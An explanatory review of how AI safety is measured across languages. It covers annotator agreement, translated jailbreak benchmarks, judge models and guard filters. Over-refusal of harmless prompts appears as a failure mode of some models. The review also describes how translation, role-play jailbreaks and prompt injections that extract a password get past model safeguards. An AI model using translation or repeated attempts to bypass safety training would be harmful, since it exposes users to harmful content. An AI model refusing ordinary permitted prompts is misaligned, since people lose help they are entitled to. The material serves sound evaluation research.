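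Unclear instructions tend to make the same items hard for every labeller. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human labellers on general text, not safety data specifically. When two of the people disagreed about a text, models agreed much less often with the third person and with one another. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the text or the instructions. Careless mistakes would presumably be spread more evenly across the texts.

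*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that models also disagree, with any two of its model labellers giving conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Fatigue can't be the reason, because models don't get tired. The paper infers that people would differ even more, but it didn't test this.

BabelSafe leaves labellers less to interpret by giving them a specific rule and asking only whether the text breaks it. Five models supplied the official labels, and Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if at least four agreed. They then hired native or primary speakers of each language as crowd workers. Ten people judged each of 1,040 items, and 81.6% of their individual answers matched the official labels.

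In BabelSafe, agreement varied more by type of text than by language. It averaged 88.1% for simple queries and 72.6% for responses written to be borderline, and for the borderline responses it ranged only from 69.5% in Italian to 75.0% in Chinese. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, has a similar pattern in the agreement between its judge model and human reviewers. Kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.69 across languages, but from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions. BabelSafe's languages all have plenty of text online, so its narrow range may not extend to a language with less, such as Hausa.

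In BabelSafe, majority voting raised the crowd's agreement with the official labels on borderline responses from 72.6% to 82.7%. If everyone had made mistakes independently and at the same rate on every item, a majority of ten people would have matched the official label about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that people tended to disagree with the models on the same items. On roughly one response in six, the crowd either tied or favoured the other label. The models could be wrong about those items, or the crowd could have misunderstood the rules, and more votes from the same crowd wouldn't show which.

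A better test would be to clarify the rule and have several groups label the items again. If the disagreement disappears, the old instructions probably caused it. If members of each group agree with one another but still differ from the other groups, the disagreement is probably real.

### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten people from several countries label an English post that contains an insult known only in South Africa. The two South Africans call it harmful, but the other eight see nothing wrong, so the majority label is harmless. Two careless labelers could produce the same eight-to-two split, and a dataset that keeps only the majority label can't distinguish their mistakes from the South Africans' knowledge. BabelSafe's filter goes further and removes disputed items entirely. This gives cleaner labels, but the test can't measure how a model handles the removed items.

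The usual reply is that a product still needs one rule, because a chatbot has to either answer or refuse, and a rating of "20% harmful" doesn't determine which. Minority judgements aren't automatically right, either. Two people in ten might want to ban criticism of a politician they like.

I think the reply is right about products but not about datasets.

A developer can keep every label, along with the labeller's country, and still choose a single rule for each product. It could treat a post as harmful when most people from the targeted group say so, or set different rules for different countries. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe a guard model that accepts a written policy from the customer, so the rule can vary from place to place. Someone still has to choose the rule, however many labels are collected.

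### What the work costs the people who do it

Labelling safety data means reading threats, abuse and descriptions of violence for hours. Ning and colleagues warn that annotators risk emotional fatigue and secondary trauma, which is distress from prolonged exposure to such material. They offered their annotators mental health resources and regular check-ins, but do not report how many were harmed. Singh and colleagues note that fatigue can also affect the labels, so protecting annotators probably improves the data too.

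Measuring agreement requires more than one person to label the same text, which exposes more people to abusive content. The hate-speech team in the slice audit restricted repeat labelling for this reason.

For Nemotron 3.5, one in-house annotator labelled each combination of prompt, image and response. The annotators worked in three ways:

- They received a prompt and an image description, and looked for a matching image.
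- They received an image and wrote a prompt for it.
- They found the image and wrote the prompt themselves.

Searching for a matching image was 25–30% slower than writing a prompt for a supplied one. The same person labelled the whole of each item. A quality check sent suspect labels back to that person, and a final audit covered a random 10%. Singh and colleagues mention annotation cost and annotator welfare as general difficulties, but don't say whether either led them to use one labeller per item.

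A quality check can catch obvious mistakes, but calculating kappa, a measure of agreement between labelers, requires a second person to label items without seeing the first person's answers. The team collected this data in English and then translated it into 12 languages, so a phrase that is harmless in English but insulting when translated into Hindi could keep its "safe" label. The team used synthetic data for some harms that are unsafe for people to write about, but anyone who checks that data still has to read it.

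Double-labelling a random sample is a reasonable compromise. Labelling 1,000 prompts twice takes 2,000 readings, but labelling all of them once and a tenth of them again takes 1,100. With 100 shared prompts, the kappa of 0.80 in the earlier worked example would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. That is precise enough to detect very poor labelling, but not to tell a good team from a slightly better one. A developer could instead use the second readings for prompts about politics and religion, which would reveal more disagreement, but the resulting kappa would no longer describe the whole dataset.

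## How can jailbreak robustness be compared fairly between languages?

A fair comparison changes only the language and keeps the model, the request, the number of attempts and the grading standard the same. This is hard in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them, either because the tests weren't comparable or because the rate was a poor measure of safety. Translation makes both problems more likely.

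Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model is less safe in Swahili than in English. The test has six steps, and an error at any of them can look like a safety gap or hide a real one:

| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Choose harmful prompts | Some of the prompts are harmless |
| Translate them | The translator refuses or softens the worst ones |
| Check the translations | The Swahili prompt asks a different question |
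| Sample several answers | One lucky answer decides the result, or one language gets more attempts |
| Grade the answers | Nonsense counts as safe, or as harmful |
| Compare the languages | There are too few prompts, or only the averages are compared |

### Choosing and translating the prompts

Most developers would start from an existing benchmark, such as MultiJail, XSafety or M-ALERT.

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 15 prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. The Anthropic data consist of conversations, so the team kept only the first sentence of each. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, three from each resource tier, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample. The team aimed for more than 97% of the translations to pass.

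In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety mostly from Chinese material. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from a Chinese benchmark, and the other is a set of English multiple-choice questions about physical danger. The team removed sentences specific to China and kept 200 items per category. Google Translate produced the first draft in each language, and professional translators proofread it twice, changing 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They also adapted sentences whose harm didn't carry over to the target culture, which makes the prompts more realistic but less closely matched between languages.

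Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, created M-ALERT by translating a large English benchmark into four European languages. They translated each prompt with three systems and kept the version with the best automatic quality score, or discarded the prompt if every version scored too low. They then checked the results with a second metric and human evaluation.

| | MultiJail | XSafety | M-ALERT |
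|---|---|---|---|
| Original language | English | Mostly Chinese | English |
| Prompts per language | 315 | 2,800 | 15,000 |
| Languages | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Low-resource languages | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Bengali | None |
| Translation | Native speakers | Google Translate, then proofreaders | Best of three systems |
| Original judge model | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama Guard 3 |

The largest of the three has no low-resource languages, and the smallest has the most. Other safety benchmarks also tend to neglect these languages. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 27 safety benchmarks and found that only 7 focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks they included.

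Some prompts in these benchmarks aren't clearly harmful. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 rated the English wording of all 315 MultiJail prompts and classified 45 (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One asks how to *stop* criminals from using the writer's credit card. Cutting conversations down to their first sentence may have produced some of these prompts. If a model refuses such a prompt in English but answers it in Swahili, a careless test would record a safety failure in Swahili, when the mistake was over-refusal in English.

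Translation can also remove prompts, because a language model trained for safety may refuse to translate a harmful request. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, used language models to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages. In the two sets that needed repair, 978 of the 6,820 translations (14%) failed at first, and repeated attempts reduced this to four. Some of these failures were formatting errors or missing messages rather than refusals. But a team that drops failed translations without reporting them could lose the most harmful prompts in only some languages, which would make those languages look safer.

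Checking the format isn't enough either. Al Sahili and colleagues found that 1.2% of the items they audited passed the format checks but were still in English. If a Bengali test includes such items, its score partly reflects robustness in English.

Human translators make mistakes too. Zhang and colleagues asked one native speaker each of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate all 945 MultiJail translations in those languages. The raters called 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the total. One Bengali translation turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, and a Chinese translation changed drugging someone's drink to secretly drinking it. A model's answer to a mistranslated question is poor evidence of how the model handles the original.

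Translation errors may have little effect on the average rate of unsafe answers. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate across non-English languages rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

### Sampling and grading the answers

Chat models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt, a number they chose using simulated models that differed only in their general level of safety. In the simulation, the main statistical pattern explained 24% of the variation in results with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten. The real models' answers were least consistent in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, so a single attempt is least reliable in the languages that matter most for these tests.

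Each language also needs the same number of attempts. If a model gives an unsafe answer on 10% of attempts, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Neuwinger and colleagues note that when several jailbreak wordings are tried on one prompt, the higher cumulative rate reflects the extra attempts, not a stronger attack. The same applies to trying several languages. In the 2023 MultiJail test, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate per language was 10.19%, but 44.76% of the prompts drew an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages. The lower figure describes the risk to someone who uses one language, but a persistent attacker with a translation tool could reach the higher one.

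Incoherent answers can make a model look safer than it is, as they did for Vicuna in Bengali. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 never refused a prompt in Yoruba. The study says that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflects poor comprehension, and recommends reporting any safety score together with how often the model understood the prompt. A fall in refusals can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that fewer refusals alone don't show that an attack worked, because the answers still have to be harmful.

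Poor comprehension probably looked like safety in Deng and colleagues' experiment with a role-play jailbreak. When they combined the English jailbreak with harmful requests in other languages, ChatGPT answered unsafely 80.92% of the time. When they translated the jailbreak as well, the rate fell to 58.66%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. They suspect that the model didn't fully understand the translated instructions. A better model might understand them and answer unsafely more often.

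One remedy is to grade safety and language quality separately, as Azime and colleagues do in AfriGuard, so that a garbled answer can count as safe but useless instead of inflating the safety score. *TukaBench* recommends reporting the share of harmful answers together with the share that are off-topic or incoherent. Models did worse in lower-resource languages by this combined measure, a pattern that is less clear from harmful answers alone. The two shares should still appear separately, since an incoherent answer is a failure but isn't dangerous.

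An extreme score in one language is a reason to read the model's answers. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 94.92% of MultiJail prompts in Swahili, but only 22.22% in Bengali and 19.68% in Javanese. The model may really be that unsafe in Swahili, or the judge model may be counting garbled Swahili as harmful. Including Swahili raises the average from 13.5% across the other nine languages to 21.7% across all ten, so the overall average alone would mislead readers about the other nine.

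### How many prompts are enough?

Small tests can detect a large gap with English but can't rank the other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave between five and eight unsafe answers to the 75 prompts in each of five languages other than English. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe answers is about 3% to 15% for Tagalog (five unsafe answers) and 5% to 20% for Swahili (eight). These intervals overlap too much to show which language is less safe. The overall gap with English is more convincing, because the model gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 prompts in other languages and none to the 75 in English.

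If the prompts in the two languages were unrelated, a developer would need about 680 per language to reliably distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 15%, which is more than twice the size of MultiJail. Using translations of the same prompts can reduce this number, because the developer can compare the answers prompt by prompt.

### The conditional bypass rate

The conditional bypass rate compares languages prompt by prompt, counting only the prompts that the model answered safely in English. Consider two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful prompts:

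| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 90 | 60 |
| Safe in English, unsafe after translation | 18 | 12 |
| Conditional bypass rate | 18 ÷ 90 = 20% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Raw attack success rate in English | 10% | 40% |
| Raw rate after translation, if all English failures persist | 28% | 52% |
| Raw rate after translation, if none persist | 18% | 12% |

Both models lose a fifth of their safe answers after translation, although model B is far less safe in English. If every English failure persists after translation, model B is also far less safe in the other language. If none persist, model B is slightly safer than model A in that language and much safer than it was in English. The conditional rate is the same in both cases because it excludes prompts that got unsafe answers in English. It measures how much of a model's English safety remains after translation, so a developer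 should report it with both raw rates.

Random variation can also produce a conditional bypass rate above zero when there is no gap between languages. Suppose a model answers unsafely on one attempt in ten, whatever the prompt or language. It will answer unsafely in Swahili on about 10% of the prompts it answered safely in English, and it would do the same on a second run in English. Running the English test twice gives a baseline, and only the excess over that baseline can be due to the language.

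### Why over-refusal belongs beside the attack success rate

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts in English and 95% in Thai, but also refuses 5% of harmless prompts in English and 40% in Thai. If it gives a harmful answer to every harmful prompt it doesn't refuse, its attack success rate is 10% in English and 5% in Thai. The model looks safer in Thai, but the attack success rate doesn't account for how many more harmless prompts it refuses in that language.

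Reporting both how often a model answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones helps to distinguish a more cautious model from a less accurate one. If a model refuses more prompts of both kinds in a language, it may simply be more cautious there. If it answers more harmful prompts and also refuses more harmless ones, it is worse at telling them apart in that language. More refusal training might then lower the attack success rate, but would probably make the model refuse even more harmless prompts.

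Models differ in which error they make. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. The models tested in *TukaBench* often refused close to half of the harmless prompts, and the clearest difference between languages was in off-topic answers, which were more common in African languages than in English. A control set of harmless prompts can therefore also reveal comprehension problems unrelated to an attack.

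### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

When a model answers a Bengali prompt unsafely, the cause could be a weak model, a difficult prompt, a general problem with Bengali or a problem with that prompt in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues try to separate these using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Their equation for the probability of a safe answer is:

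P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four of the parameters do most of the work:

| Parameter | Meaning | How it would appear in the data |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | One model is safer than others on most prompts |
| β | The prompt's hardness in English | Most models struggle with one prompt |
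| γ | The language's general difficulty | Most models do worse on most prompts in one language |
| τ | The gap for one prompt in one language | Most models struggle with one prompt only in that language |

The parameter δ allows one model to be stronger or weaker in a particular language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

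Suppose a model has θ = 1.5, a prompt has β = 0, and the adjustments have no effect (α = 1 and δ = 0). The probability of a safe answer in English is σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language with γ = 0.5, it falls to σ(1.0), or 73%. A bad translation that adds τ = 2 lowers it further, to σ(−1.0), or 27%. A raw attack success rate would combine the drop caused by the language with the one caused by the translation.

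Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation to 1.9 million answers to MultiJail prompts in ten languages. The answers came from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. A configuration is a model with a particular setting for how randomly it chooses words. The 61 configurations covered only 16 models, many of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

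### Some models were less safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest attack success rate in English rather than in a low-resource language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, which leaves less room for a large gap between languages.

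Configurations of the same model behave very similarly, so finding the reversal in 22 of 61 configurations is weaker evidence than it sounds. Using one configuration per model, Zhang and colleagues found it in 6 of 16 models.

Grok may have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts. To test this, Zhang and colleagues checked its answers in English and the three low-resource languages for signs of incomprehension, such as asking for a translation or replying off-topic. After they removed these answers and those blocked by the developer's filter, the English rate was 22.3%, still well above Javanese at 16.1%, Swahili at 15.0% and Bengali at 12.5%. However, they counted every refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so the check would miss refusals triggered by one alarming word when the model didn't understand the rest of the prompt.

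Another objection is that MultiJail's prompts came from English speakers and may work better in English. The team therefore repeated the analysis on part of XSafety with 53 configurations, and again found 22 that were least safe in English. They describe XSafety as English-authored too, but most of it was originally in Chinese, so the second test answers the objection better than they claim.

Both totals are 22, but only by coincidence. On XSafety, eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal, and eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time. Which models are less safe in English seems to depend partly on the prompts.

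Results for Llama-3.1-8B also suggest this. The model gave no unsafe English answers to the 75 prompts in the translational note, but on M-ALERT, English was the least safe of the five languages. There, 97.2% of its English answers were safe, compared with 98.8% to 99.4% in the other languages. Prompts about propaganda account for much of the difference. Only 55% of the model's English answers to them were safe, compared with at least 93% in every other language. The two tests also used different languages and judge models, so the prompts may not be the only reason the results differ.

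### What mistranslation explains

Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. Most translations in MultiJail are good enough, and most prompts with a gap have some other problem. But bad translations are more common among the largest gaps. Of the 50 highest values of τ in the three languages with native-speaker ratings, six came from severely mistranslated prompts, compared with two expected by chance.

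The hot-wiring prompt alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps in the study, in languages from Swahili to Italian. Zhang and colleagues report that gaps are larger for physical harms, with theft at the top. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 tagged as theft have an average τ of 4.0. Without the seven from the hot-wiring prompt, that average would fall to about 2.1, lower than for most other categories. Theft is therefore poor evidence for the broader claim about physical harms, though the claim may be right, since weapons still rank fairly high.

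Native speakers also examined 30 prompts that had a perfect translation but a very large gap. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, but the gaps in the other 18 remain unexplained. One mismatch was a reference to a US Social Security number, which means little to many Bengali speakers.

A developer can still use τ to decide which prompts to check first. Having native speakers check the 50 prompts with the largest gaps is much cheaper than having them review every translation, and it is likely to find the errors that most distort the comparison.

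### How well does the equation predict?

Zhang and colleagues tested the equation on answers they had held back. They report AUC, the chance that the equation predicts a higher probability of safety for a randomly chosen safe answer than for a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

| Held-back data | Full equation | Best simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the answers | 0.940 | 0.896 |
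| A whole language | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| A whole model family | 0.834 | 0.863 |

The first score is high partly because the task is fairly easy. When the equation is used to predict GPT-4.1-mini's answer to a prompt at one randomness setting, the data used to fit it usually include the same model's answer to that prompt at another setting.

Predicting results in a whole new language is a harder test, and 0.875 is a good score. But τ doesn't contribute to that score, because no one can estimate a prompt's gap in a language without data from it, and the equation scores the same without τ. The result mainly shows that prompts that are difficult in nine languages tend to be difficult in a tenth. A simple average of each prompt's results in the other languages might have done nearly as well, but it wasn't among the alternatives tested.

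For a new model family, the equation did worse than looking up how often other models had answered the same prompt safely in the same language, so it is more useful for diagnosing where a known set of models fails than for predicting how safe a new developer's model will be.

### What the equation assumes

The equation gives each model one general level of robustness, instead of separate levels for weapons, fraud and self-harm. This assumption fits MultiJail well, where the main statistical factor was 7.4 times as strong as the second. On XSafety the ratio was 3.3, barely above the team's cut-off of 3.

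The equation also needs some prompts that are equally hard in every language, because otherwise a difficult language would look the same as a set of prompts that all have gaps. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose results varied least between languages as these "anchors". In simulations, this worked well when the gaps went in both directions. But when half the prompts had gaps in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. If translation made most Swahili prompts slightly milder, the equation could wrongly attribute the effect to Swahili itself.

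Using English as the reference affects the results for individual prompts more than the results for models. When each of the other nine languages was the reference instead, English was still the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. But two lists of the 100 largest gaps made with different reference languages share only about 55 entries on average, so a prompt's exact place on the list means little.

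Finally, the equation treats the grades as correct. If GPT-5.2 graded Javanese answers more leniently than English ones, Javanese would appear to be an easier language to stay safe in than it is, and grading more answers with the same judge would not correct the error.

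## Can automatic judges and safety filters be trusted outside English?

Evaluators use judge models because a multilingual test can produce more answers than people have time to read. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested four models, each with and without its safeguards, on 1,800 prompts in six languages, which produced 14,400 answers. At a minute per answer, people fluent in languages such as Thai and Arabic would need 240 hours to read them all. The researchers had GPT-5-mini compare the answers instead.

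A judge that is less accurate in Thai than in English can hide a real safety gap between the two languages or make one appear where none exists. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in both languages, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful English answers.

- If the judge catches only half of the harmful Thai answers, it reports 9% in English and 5% in Thai, so the model looks safer in Thai.
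- If it catches 90% in Thai too, but also flags a tenth of the harmless Thai answers because they are garbled, it reports 9% in English and 18% in Thai.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out, so equal scores don't prove equal safety.

### A joint test in ten languages

In the months before February 2025, AI safety institutes and similar government offices from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested safeguards and a judge model. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

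The stated aim was to improve methods, not to rank models. The two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The lessons about grading are less dated, although the report doesn't name the judge model.

The full test had 699 prompts: 251 for jailbreaking, 148 for privacy, and 100 each for intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating all of them into nine languages would give 6,291 prompts, which fits the published total of "over 6,000". But the Cantonese test had only 148 prompts and the Farsi test 248, and neither included the jailbreaking set.

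The jailbreaking prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a developer's instructions, for example to make a chatbot reveal a password. This is different from asking for bomb-making instructions. The testers also put the developer's instructions and the attack in the same message, which made it less clear which instructions the model should follow.

People graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and also recorded whether it was a refusal. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's (the report doesn't reveal which model is which). Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English, but the results varied by type of harm:

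- **Jailbreaking** was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Injection worked on one model in 63.7% of Japanese attempts and 26.3% of English ones. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%.
- **Intellectual property** was the strongest category in most languages.
- **Privacy** went against the usual pattern. English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

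The Korean team compared the models' Korean and English answers prompt by prompt. The injection worked only in Korean in 98 cases and only in English in 29. A split this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the results come from a single run.

### Where the judge and people disagreed

| Language | Judge and human labels that differed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
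| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

An automatic judge isn't necessarily less reliable outside English. How often the judge disagreed with people didn't depend on how much text a language has online. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, and Swahili was among the languages where it was lowest. In Mandarin, the judge disagreed with people more often than in English about safety, but less often about refusals. In *IndicSafe*, agreement varied little between languages.

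The low disagreement figures need some caution, though. Jailbreaking produced the most disagreement in every non-English language where it was tested, and the Cantonese tests didn't include it. The Swahili and Malay tests did, but the graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked. A low figure could therefore mean that the judge was accurate or that some graders went along with its verdict. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdict in future tests.

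The high figures are also hard to interpret. The French team agreed with the judge 97% of the time on whether answers were acceptable, but on two of the datasets they disagreed in about 8% of cases on whether an answer was a refusal. Much of the 8.3% for French may therefore reflect differences over what counts as a refusal, which matter less than missing a dangerous answer.

Poor reading of the language can't explain all the judge's errors, because many of the answers were in English. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and 62% of the answers in one part of the Japanese test were also in English. The judge's most common mistake, which it also made in English, was to accept a harmful answer because it opened with a warning. In one French example, the judge recorded that the attack had failed even though the answer contained the password, "Delta012". The model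 had declined to reveal the password but added a reminder that it was *not* "Delta012".

Other errors did depend on the language. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite, and the judge usually missed refusals that didn't come at the start of a response. The judge also gave different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man who defends his town with illegal ammunition. He was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one.

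### A judge can be 95% right and miss most of the harm

The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model, which makes it possible to calculate three common scores. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. F1 combines them and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

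| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers flagged by mistake | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 51% | 37% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with people on 95% of the second model's answers but missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable ones. Agreement was high because most answers were acceptable, and the judge passed all of those.

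Relying on the judge would have given rates of unacceptable responses of about 10% and 3% for the two models, while people found 20% and 7.5%. The judge still ranked the two models correctly, so, like GPT-4 in the Aya study, it could help a developer choose the safer model but not measure how safe that model was.

### Translation and unclear rules affect the grades too

Some disagreements came from the prompts. An English prompt about *forging* handwriting became a Malay prompt about *copying* it, which sounds much more innocent. Another prompt involved T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Cantonese annotator judged answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright has expired in Canada, so helping someone copy it there would not have been wrong.

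The translators had instructions to leave personal names, computer code and most technical terms unchanged. This keeps prompts comparable across languages but produces mixed-language text that few people would write. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each culture, although that makes the languages harder to compare, as with XSafety.

Annotators also applied the grading rules differently. One model warned against fake videos of public figures and then explained how to make them. The Cantonese annotator thought the guidelines counted this as acceptable, but found that questionable. Other annotators rejected similar answers. If the Cantonese annotator and the judge both treated a warning as enough, they would often agree but could both be wrong.

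The four Korean reviewers disagreed in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed a verdict on a second reading. The report doesn't include a kappa for their agreement, so it's unclear whether, and by how much, the automatic judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with each other. Its recommendations include clearer rules for borderline answers, more than two labels, blind grading and a second reader.

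### Guard models trained on translations

Guard models make similar decisions while a product is running. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a language model on prompts and answers with labels such as "safe" or "unsafe".

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built guard models for 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai but no language of sub-Saharan Africa. About 1.47 million of the 1.91 million training examples are machine translations of an English dataset, and most of the rest are real conversations with chatbots. Models labelled the English examples, and each translation kept the label of its original. GPT-4o alone labelled the real conversations.

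Three annotators per item then checked 50 items in each of 16 languages. They rated the quality of the translations at 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority labels for the English and translated versions matched almost perfectly (alpha = 0.94), but the same people judged both versions of each item, which probably raised that figure. Individual annotators agreed only moderately on what was harmful (alpha = 0.46). Translation therefore seems to have preserved the labels, although the labels themselves are open to dispute.

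The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the larger PolyGuard model based on Qwen2.5, beside Meta's Llama Guard 3:

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard's own test, prompts | 68.0 | 87.1 |
| PolyGuard's own test, answers | 65.7 | 74.1 |
| MultiJail, English | 79.9 | 93.9 |
| MultiJail, other languages | 78.1 | 86.4 |
| XSafety, English | 60.8 | 72.1 |
| XSafety, other languages | 25.7 | 35.3 |
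| Aegis, English | 67.4 | 87.9 |
| Aegis, translated | 62.2 | 83.0 |
| Aegis, code-switched | 66.9 | 85.1 |

PolyGuard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 in every row. Its lead on its own test is the least surprising, because the training and test prompts come from the same source. On MultiJail, PolyGuard had a larger gap between English and the other languages than Llama Guard 3 did, but it still scored higher both in English and in the other languages. A small gap can mean that a filter is mediocre in every language.

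All the filters that Kumar and colleagues tested on XSafety did worse outside English, most by a wide margin. Models supplied the benchmark's labels, so labeling errors could explain part of the drop. F1 also depends on what share of the test prompts are harmful, which makes scores from different benchmarks hard to compare.

Kumar and colleagues also removed low-quality translations from the training data, but this didn't reliably improve the results. The effects differed between the two larger models. The researchers suspect that messy translations helped the Qwen version handle messy text in the benchmarks. A higher translation score therefore doesn't guarantee a better filter.

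### Local content is harder than a new language

Most of these tests consist of translated English prompts. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, added prompts about local subjects in seven Southeast Asian languages, each with an English version. They tested 20 models and four commercial services as filters on three kinds of material:

1. General prompts and answers from English benchmarks, which annotators edited after machine translation.
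2. Prompts that native speakers wrote about local subjects, with a clearly safe or harmful intent.
3. Requests for content about things people shouldn't do in a particular country, where a filter has to know the local norm.

The scores are AUPRC, not F1. AUPRC summarises precision and recall across every cut-off for calling something harmful, and a perfect filter scores 100. The average score for prompts was lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.7 points on the first kind, 6.1 on the second and 5.4 on the third. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

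Changing the content had a much larger effect. Even in English, filters scored about 36 points lower on the third kind of prompt than on general prompts. They did well on the second kind, so local names and places alone caused little trouble. Their scores fell when judging a request required knowledge of why it would offend people in Thailand or Indonesia.

The 36-point drop probably overstates the problem. A filter that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of harmful items, and the researchers counted the third set's many "sensitive" prompts as safe, which lowers this baseline. For answers, where they counted sensitive items as harmful, the drop was only 21 points. The comparison between languages isn't affected, since both versions of a prompt have the same label.

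Telling a model to consider local norms helped only when it had already learned something about them. The instruction raised the score of a model with extensive Southeast Asian pretraining by 7.3 points in the local languages, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5. The first model hadn't trained on the benchmark's safety data, so general knowledge of the region seems to explain the difference.

Results also depend on the cut-off, the probability of harm above which a guard model flags content. Two of the guard models had their best F1 at a cut-off of about 0.1, rather than the usual 0.5. A developer who tests a filter only at its default cut-off may reject one that needs adjusting. Adjustment won't fix everything, however. At its default cut-off, Llama Guard 3 misclassified more than 99% of the cases in which a harmless prompt had received a harmful answer.

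There is less evidence for African languages, beyond the poor guard-model results in Ewe on UbuntuGuard. PolyGuard's training data wouldn't directly fill that gap.

### Do newer filters solve the problem?

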